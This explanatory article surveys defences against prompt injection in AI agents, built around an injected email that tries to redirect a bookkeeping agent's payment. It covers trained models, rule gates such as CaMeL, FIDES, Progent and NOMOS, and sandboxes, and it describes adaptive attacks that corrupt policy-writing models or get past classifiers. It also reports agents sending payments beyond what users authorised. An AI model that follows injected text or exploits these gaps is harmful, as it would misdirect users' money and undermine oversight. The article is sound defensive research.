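The test was also small, with 40 tasks, so 47.5% against 27.5% means 19 failures against 11. If the two sets of results were independent, chance would produce a gap that wide roughly one time in ten. The larger collection also did worse in two of the three other comparisons, but only slightly (11 failures against 10, and 8 against 6), and it did better in the third (5 against 6). The 40 tasks involve only 17 attacker goals, and all ten Slack tasks share one. He and colleagues chose tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded against the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the percentages don't estimate how often an agent would fail in general. They also haven't checked their grading model against human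 judgement.

Other developers have used the same idea. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) adds an attack to its archive only if known techniques explain it poorly. Google rewards new manipulation techniques in its testing of Gemini 4, according to *AutoPI* (2026), but hasn't published figures on how many techniques the testing covers.

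### Teaching the agent to finish the job

An agent can avoid every injection by giving up whenever a document looks odd. Training that rewards only the final outcome doesn't distinguish well between giving up and being hijacked, since both earn zero. PIPETTE therefore trains the agent to check, before each call, whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect it and whether the planned call serves a goal the user authorised. The agent may use facts from tool results to pursue that goal but may not adopt new goals from them.

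It also scores single tokens. During training, the developer knows exactly where the injection is, so the program can ask how likely the model would find each token if told to ignore the injection, and how likely if told to obey it:

token score = log( p(token | told to ignore) / p(token | told to obey) )

Suppose a token that begins a payment to the stranger has a probability of 0.02 in the first case and 0.80 in the second. Its score is log(0.02/0.80), or about −3.7, so training makes the token less likely. The method limits how much any single score can count. Training on outcomes alone cut the success rate of the forged-marker attack against Qwen3-4B from 46.2% to 3.6%, but the share of clean tasks completed also fell, from 61.9% to 59.8%. With the checks and the token scores added, the attack succeeded 1.4% of the time and the model completed 64.9% of clean tasks.

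The table compares the full method with earlier kinds of training. The adaptive column shows how many of the 40 tasks the stronger of two searches broke.

| Model and training | Fixed attacks, average success | Tasks broken by adaptive search | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no defence | 13.5% | 7 of 40 | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta-SecAlign | 0.8% | 5 of 40 | 29.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PIPETTE | 0.4% | 1 of 40 | 41.2% |
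| Qwen3.6 27B, no defence | 17.7% | 28 of 40 | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, SecOPD | 0.5% | 12 of 40 | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, PIPETTE | 0.5% | 2 of 40 | 92.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's instruction hierarchy | 47.3% | 37 of 40 | 50.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, PIPETTE added | 2.2% | 4 of 40 | 49.5% |

Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD resist fixed attacks about as well as PIPETTE, and only the adaptive search shows a difference between them. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-20b to rank instructions by their source, but the search still broke nearly every task, so this training doesn't guarantee protection against adaptive attacks. The search used a 4-billion-parameter attacking model, and He and colleagues expect that a larger budget could break more.

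PIPETTE's check on goals wouldn't stop the timber payment, because the manager authorised paying the supplier and the email only supplies a fact for doing so.

### A lower rate without a boundary

Critics of these methods object that training only makes models confuse instructions with data less often. A parameterised query blocks even an injection that nobody has seen before, but a trained model may fail on one. Attacks that imitate a model's private reasoning support this objection. OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.1 to follow the instruction hierarchy when an early version of GPT-Red began to write these attacks, and GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them. GPT-5.6 resists 95.9%, but it was trained on GPT-Red's attacks after the technique had been found. Guo and colleagues found a similar weakness when they froze their improved model and trained an attacker against it. The attacker's success rate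 started low and kept climbing.

The objection is sound, but it matters most for a developer who relies on training alone. Suppose the second model approves 15% of dangerous calls, and training cuts the agent's compliance with injections from 20% to 2%. The share of injections that succeed then falls from 3% to 0.3%.

The miss rate may not stay at 15%, however, because training probably removes the crude attacks first, and those lead to the calls that a gate catches most easily. If the gate misses half of what remains, the success rate is 1%, and if it misses everything, the rate is 2%, still below the original 3%. A tenfold reduction in compliance therefore helps whatever the miss rate, but a doubled miss rate would cancel out a reduction from 20% to 10%.

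### Could the same training harden the gate?

A gate that reads untrusted text can be misled by it, as an agent can, so the same training methods should work for gates. A developer could adapt SecAlign by pairing each contaminated record with the correct verdict and the verdict the injected text is meant to produce. The nearest test is in *IH-Challenge*, where the trained model also monitored its own replies. The monitor read the whole conversation, including the attack, and human attackers' success fell from 11.7% of tasks (31) to 7.1% (19, from a slightly different total), a difference that chance could explain. Guo and colleagues didn't test an untrained monitor against these attackers, so the result doesn't show that the training improved the monitoring. An agent and a gate trained on the same collection of attacks may also both be vulnerable to attacks missing from it.

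Auto mode's classifier would gain less from this training, because it never receives tool results. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier treated the user's consent as covering more than it did. Correcting that would require training on pairs of actions, one that the user agreed to and one that only concerns the same subject. For example, the user might have agreed to pay a timber supplier for the first order, but not to pay for the second before it arrives. An attacking model could help find such pairs if it were rewarded only when the agent proposed the unauthorized action and the classifier approved it.

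The gate would also need training on harmless examples that look just as suspicious. Without them, it could flag too much legitimate content, as the detector WARD-2B did when it flagged most legitimate notices after researchers retrained it on malicious pop-ups.

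## Rules enforced outside the model

A rule gate decides by fixed program logic, so no wording of the timber email can get it to approve a payment to an account that isn't on the joinery firm's list.

Computer security has had a name for this kind of component since J. P. Anderson's 1972 planning study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks every access against a policy, and Narisetty and colleagues use Anderson's three requirements as a checklist for agents:

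- The monitor is always invoked. If the gate checks the payment tool but the agent can also reach the bank through a shell command, the gate fails this requirement.
- It is tamper-proof, so neither the agent nor an outsider can change the monitor or its rules.
- It is small enough to verify. People can read the whole thing and work out what it will do.

A language model fails the last requirement because nobody can inspect its billions of weights and work out which payments it will approve, whereas a person can easily check a list of forty account numbers.

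An attacker can still reword an injection to make the agent propose a harmful action that the rules permit, such as paying a genuine supplier twice. The firm running the agent can look for such actions in advance by reading its rules.

### Two models, only one of them with tools

An early design for keeping outside text away from the tools came from Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. Between them sits a controller, which is ordinary software. It summarises an email like this:

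1. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name VAR1 and gives the privileged model only the name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to display VAR2, and the summary appears on the user's screen.

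An injection can corrupt the quarantined model's summary, but that model can't send mail or pay anyone. The privileged model receives neither the untrusted text nor the summary, since the summary may contain the injection. Willison made one exception, for cases where the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then confirm that the output is one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

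He also called his solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that leaks outside text to the privileged model undoes the protection.

The timber email gets past this design even when the controller works perfectly. The privileged model could request the account number in the email, receive the name VAR3 in place of the number, and order a payment to VAR3. The stranger would then have chosen the account even though the privileged model never received the stranger's instruction.

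### The wrong account number in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, also tags each value with its source. The tag, called a capability, records who may read the value too. CaMeL turns the user's command into a program in a Python-like language, then checks the inputs and outputs of every step. Willison credits it with fixing a flaw in his pattern.

For the joinery firm, a model would write the program from the office manager's request alone, before anything opens the inbox:

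1. For each email, have a quarantined model extract the supplier's name, the amount and the account number.
2. Look up the purchase order for that supplier.
3. If the amounts match, pay the amount to the account.

The stranger's email can only supply values, such as an account number. It can't add a step, such as mailing out the payroll file, because the program is already complete. When the program reaches the payment for the sixth email, CaMeL has the account number tagged as coming from that email. If the firm's rule for the payment tool accepts account numbers only from the firm's own records or from the manager, CaMeL refuses the payment, however the stranger worded the email.

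The rule would also block the five legitimate payments, since those account numbers came from emails too. A better program would take the account number from the supplier's entry in the firm's records. The sixth email could still trigger a payment of 4,800 euros, but the money would go to the real timber supplier. Without either this change or a rule for the payment tool, CaMeL would pay the stranger, even though it records that the account number came from an email.

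According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens. The loss of completed tasks depends heavily on the model. In *NOMOS*, a paper about another rule gate, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) report that this loss ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points across six configurations.

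### The same payment and a plain allowlist

An allowlist, such as the firm's list of its suppliers' accounts, is simpler than CaMeL. It blocks the timber payment without tracking where the account number came from, and it works whether the agent was hijacked or made a mistake. It stops this attack as well as CaMeL does, and its few lines of code are much easier to verify.

When a supplier changes banks, the gate blocks legitimate payments until somebody updates the list, preferably after phoning the supplier to confirm the change. The agent must not be able to edit the list. Otherwise, an email could lead the agent to add the stranger's account and then pay it.

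An agent can also send money to the wrong approved payee. Yu and colleagues tested a gate that allowed payments only to payees whom the user had named or had paid before. It refused every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent sent the injected payment to someone the user had paid before, and the gate allowed it. The attacker gained nothing, but the user would have lost the money. The joinery firm could reduce this risk by also requiring an open order for the exact amount and closing the order after payment.

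Allowlists suit a small firm's payments because the firm has few suppliers. They are less useful for a request such as CaMeL's example, "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting", because nobody could have listed the right document beforehand.

### Labels that spread

FIDES, a Microsoft system, handles open-ended data with labels. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data an integrity label, which records whether an outsider could have influenced it, and a confidentiality label, which can list the people allowed to read it. When the agent combines data, the labels combine too. One untrusted email makes the whole context untrusted, and the permitted readers of a combination are those allowed to read both parts:

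readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If the manager and the sales staff may read the price list, and the manager and the accountant may read the payroll file, only the manager may receive a summary of both. Fixed rules check the labels before any consequential call. A rule might forbid payments whenever the context contains untrusted text. The idea resembles a 1977 model by K. J. Biba, in which a program that has read untrustworthy data can no longer make trusted changes.

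If that rule were applied literally, it would stop the bookkeeping agent at its first email. FIDES therefore hides a tool result in a variable if reading it would change the context's label. When the agent needs something from a hidden email, a quarantined model reads it and answers in a fixed format, such as yes or no. The software restricts which tokens the model can output, so no other text can get through, and the rules can treat such a narrow answer as safer than free text. The answer can still be false. For example, a field that accepts any account number would accept the stranger's.

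With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. When the rules were off, practical attacks got through every design that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, so hiding the text wasn't enough. With the rules on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when using GPT-4o, and 16% more when using OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. With the rules off, the extra machinery in FIDES lowered task completion by 6.3%.

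### Permission for each call

CaMeL and FIDES require the developer to rebuild the agent. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and puts a gate between it and its tools. A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool, with conditions on its arguments. For example, a rule might allow payments of up to 5,000 euros to a named payee. Rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and the gate blocks any call that matches no rule.

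Nobody could write a new policy by hand for every request, so a language model writes one from the user's request and the list of tools. At that point it has read nothing from outside. As the agent works, the model can propose changes to the policy, and now it does read tool results, which may contain an injection. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can hold together, compares the old policy with the new one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent applies the new policy P′ automatically only when

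A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change takes effect without approval only if the new policy permits nothing that the old one didn't. For example, if an agent that may send Slack messages to anyone learns the user's Slack name, a change limiting messages to that name takes effect at once. Adding permission to send email requires approval, which can come from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. On AgentDojo, 6% of the policy changes required approval.

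*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent depends on a model to filter out malicious instructions, and that a hostile tool result could get this model to relax the policy. The solver added in Progent's third version prevents this from happening silently by detecting when a policy has been relaxed, but the approver still has to judge whether it should have been.

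Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% when GPT-4o served as the agent and also wrote the policies. The approver in this test accepted every expansion of the permissions, to imitate a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore contributed nothing, and the 1.0% reflects how well GPT-4o wrote and updated the policies. The initial policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%. Later updates probably helped because many narrowed the permissions.

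### Turning a written policy into checks

The manager's request to pay matching invoices doesn't specify an account, so a policy derived from that request can't either, but the firm's written procedures might. NOMOS takes its rules from such a document. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules five times, choosing the conditions from a fixed vocabulary, and the program discards candidates that only a minority of the attempts produced. After that, the gate uses no model. It compares each call with facts recorded from tool results and the user's own messages, so the agent's own claim that the user has approved something has no effect.

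Model-written rules can be badly wrong, so ordinary code checks them before use. One retail policy required the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The model produced a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so the agent could never have used any tool. Yu and colleagues found structural defects in 29 of 79 candidate rules for an airline and in 7 of 53 for the retailer.

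A rule can also run as written but do the opposite of what the policy intended. One telecom policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiled rule blocked requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by applying the gate to transcripts of an agent that had run without it. In the runs where that agent had completed its task, the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

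With the gate in place, the share of state-changing calls that broke the airline's policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. At the retailer it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%, and about half of the remaining violations concerned two clauses that the compiled rules didn't cover. Violations were counted using an independent set of hand-written rules. The airline agent completed 47.6% of its tasks, up from 39.2%, and the retail agent completed 50.2%, down from 52.4%, though chance could explain either difference. The airline agent showed a clearer gain in consistency, with its estimated chance of completing a task in all three of three attempts rising from 23.0% to 37.0%.

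The NOMOS gate also accepts each confirmation for only one attempted change. After a customer says "yes" to a booking change, the agent needs a new confirmation to make another change, or even to retry the same one if it failed. By contrast, auto mode's classifier sometimes treated a single approval as standing permission.

A model verifier takes much more time and computation to run than a compiled gate. Yu and colleagues rebuilt PolicyGuard, the model gate for customer-service agents, and their version lengthened simulations by 74% on average. It made 347 model calls over 250 airline simulations, while the compiled gate makes none and decides in microseconds.

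In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged about 160 calls against the clauses that the hand-written rules covered, and disagreed with those rules on 77. The transcripts showed that the model was wrong in 30 of these cases and the rules in three. For example, the model rejected cancellations of bookings made 23 hours earlier, although the policy allowed cancellation within 24 hours. Most of the other disagreements depended on interpretation, such as whether one "yes" covers several changes announced together. The test used neither PolicyGuard nor the compiled gate, and it deliberately included many violations, so it doesn't give a general error rate. It suggests that fixed rules are better than the model at dates and sums, and that people have to settle what an ambiguous policy means before judging which verdict is right.

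On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Yu and colleagues compared NOMOS with Progent, using the same small model for the agent and for Progent's policies:

| Gate | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Twelve of the 16 attacks that succeeded against Progent came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without saying which account to pay, much like the timber case. NOMOS blocked those payments because its rule allowed only payees whom the user had named or had paid before. In one of the two tasks, it also blocked the legitimate payment, since the correct account number appeared only in the bill. The comparison favours NOMOS because Yu and colleagues wrote the banking policy themselves and revised it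 after watching harmless runs. It is also imprecise because there were only 16 user tasks.

### Attackers who know the rules

Most of these figures come from fixed attacks, which made many detectors look far stronger than they were. A rule should be harder to beat than a detector, because the attacker must either find a harmful action that the rules allow or corrupt a part of the system that uses a model.

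Narisetty and colleagues tried to corrupt the model that writes Progent's policies. Their attack presented the malicious action as a necessary step that was already authorised. The agent and the policy-writing model both ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They tested eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings and ran the test three times.

| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
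|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, probably because the gentler wording meant for the policy writer had less effect on the agent. The 2.6% may therefore be low because the attack was weak rather than because the gate was strong. The workspace tasks don't test the defence, because the attack never worked there even without it. With the defence, the share of user tasks completed under the standard attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls.

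Progent's developers had attacked the same component on GPT-4o, with success rates between about 0.5% and 4.2%. Yu and colleagues falsely claimed that the account holder had approved a transfer and that the payee was already known. No money reached the attacker's account, but in 4.9% of runs the agent paid a known payee instead.

People wrote all these attacks by hand, and none of the tests used an automated search like the one that beat most of the 12 defences in 2025. No one optimised an attack that stays within the permitted actions, though Narisetty and colleagues name this as their next study. The results so far fit the theory that rule gates are harder to beat, but they test it only weakly.

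### What fixed rules can't settle

A rule based on where a message came from works only if messages are labelled correctly. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) found a serious labelling mistake in OpenClaw, a personal AI agent that people can connect to their chat accounts. OpenClaw gave messages from any member of a group chat the same marker as the user's own messages. All 15 group-chat attacks worked on all five models tested. A rule gate that relied on the marker would also have treated those messages as the user's.

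A user can also mislabel text by pasting it. If the office manager copies the stranger's email into her request, the account number becomes one that "the user named", and NOMOS's banking rule would allow the payment. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if somebody forgot to label it.

Private data can escape through a side channel, without appearing in any outgoing message. For example, if a program contacts an outside website only when the firm's bank balance is above 10,000 euros, the request contains no figure, but the website's operator learns something about the balance. CaMeL's developers concluded that their own system is vulnerable to side-channel attacks after demonstrating two, one of which uses errors that an attacker triggers.

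Other harms fall within what the user asked for. An injection on a seller's page might lead an agent that may buy any suitable timber to choose an overpriced offer. Shi and colleagues put such attacks outside Progent's scope. A gate on tool calls also doesn't check what the agent tells the user. If the agent falsely reports that the timber supplier has changed banks, the manager may add the stranger's account to the approved list herself.

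The hardest cases are tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if a single sequence of tool calls and a single final response would complete it whatever the data contained. "Follow the instructions in the architect's email" is not data independent, because nobody can write the right program before reading the email. Reading it gives the architect, or anyone who has altered the email, influence over the steps.

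Yu and colleagues measured this trade-off on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where legitimate work often involves people and addresses that the agent finds by reading. Their compiler had attached a rule about unknown recipients to a tool where it could never take effect. Correcting the rule reduced the number of attacks that ran from 15 of 105 to zero, but it also cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%, because the corrected rule refused targets that the user hadn't named. Narisetty and colleagues consider such tasks the deepest open problem for rule gates. The usual solution is to ask the user, which brings back approval fatigue.

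### Sending only the unclear cases onward

A developer can let rules decide the clear cases and send the rest to a model or a person. In *SIEVE*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) present a system of the same name as a cheaper alternative to judging every action with a model. Before the agent reads anything, a model draws a graph of the expected tool calls from the user's request. For each argument, the graph records an exact value, a particular field in an earlier result, or the earlier result as a whole. Ordinary code approves a call if it fits the graph and all its arguments match.

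Every other call goes to the next layer, including calls whose arguments plainly contradict the graph. There, a model estimates how necessary the action is for the user's task, and the program combines this with three other numbers between 0 and 1:

score = 0.1 × relevance + 0.7 × necessity + 0.1 × source reliability + 0.1 × (1 − risk of the tool)

SIEVE approves the action at 0.8 or above, blocks it at 0.5 or below, and asks the user in between. For the timber payment, the numbers might be 0.8 for relevance, 0.95 for necessity, 0.2 for the reliability of a stranger's email and 1 for the risk of a payment. The score is 0.08 + 0.665 + 0.02 + 0 = 0.765, so SIEVE asks the manager. But if relevance and necessity were both 1, the payment would score 0.8 and go through even if the source's reliability were 0. The model reads the agent's history, including tool results, so rewording the email could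 raise the model's estimate of necessity.

On AgentLure, the benchmark of tasks that depend on what the agent reads, SIEVE reduced the attack success rate from 33.1% to 5.9%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 100% to 97.5%. A version that sent every monitored action to the model completed as many harmless tasks but consulted the model 3.6 times per task instead of 2.05. In an adaptive test, another model received the scoring rules and rewrote each injection once, which raised successful attacks from 19 to 24 out of 320.

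All 19 of the original failures happened because the user had told the agent to carry out a task described in an outside source, and the attacker had replaced the entire description. Neither the rules nor the model had anything genuine to compare it with. In the architect's case, the attacker would have replaced all of the architect's text in the email. Liang and colleagues conclude that the system needs evidence from another source, which for the joinery firm could be a telephone call to the architect.

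In LivePI, Zhao and colleagues ran OpenClaw on a real server with live test accounts for email and chat and a small cryptocurrency wallet. Without their defence, between 10.7% and 29.6% of their 169 attacks succeeded, depending on the model. The defence first searches incoming text for known injection patterns. Before each tool call, it then applies fixed rules to the tool, its arguments and what has happened earlier in the session, and either allows the call, blocks it or, if the case is unclear, sends it to a person for review.

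With GPT-5.3-Codex as the agent, the attack success rate fell from 27.2% to zero. In a set of harmless tasks, the defence sent eight of 899 tool calls to a person and blocked one. However, attacks that the gate sent for review were counted as failures, which is correct only if the reviewer would refuse them. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown, although a reviewer who is asked about only one call in a hundred may well read more carefully. Zhao and colleagues also wrote seven of the rules for this set-up, and they don't claim that the defence would protect other agents.

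### Sandboxes and network limits

The effect of a payment call is clear from the call itself, but a shell command may start a program that does almost anything. In LivePI's four repository attacks, the agent downloaded and ran harmful code. All four attacks worked on four of the five models, and two worked on the fifth, Claude Opus 4.6. A rule that checks only the tool's name and arguments might allow a command that runs such code.

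A sandbox applies its limits while the program runs. If the program tries to open a file outside the project or connect to a website, the sandbox blocks it, regardless of what the agent ran the program to do. The sandbox is also a reference monitor, but it checks the running program instead of the tool call. Codex uses both kinds of check, and Auto-review judges only requests to go beyond the sandbox.

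Network limits matter because stolen data has to leave by some route. Willison argued in 2023 that an agent with access to private data must not be able to contact arbitrary web addresses, and that developers should vet every service it can contact, since an approved service might pass the data on. Links and images need the same limits because their addresses can contain stolen data, which is sent when the user clicks a link or when an image is displayed, even without a click.

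A sandbox that let the bookkeeping agent reach only the mail server, the order database and the bank would keep it from uploading the payroll file to a stranger's website. The agent could still email the file unless another rule restricted the recipients. The sandbox also wouldn't stop the timber payment, because the agent has to reach the bank to do its job. To block that payment, the firm still needs its list of approved accounts.
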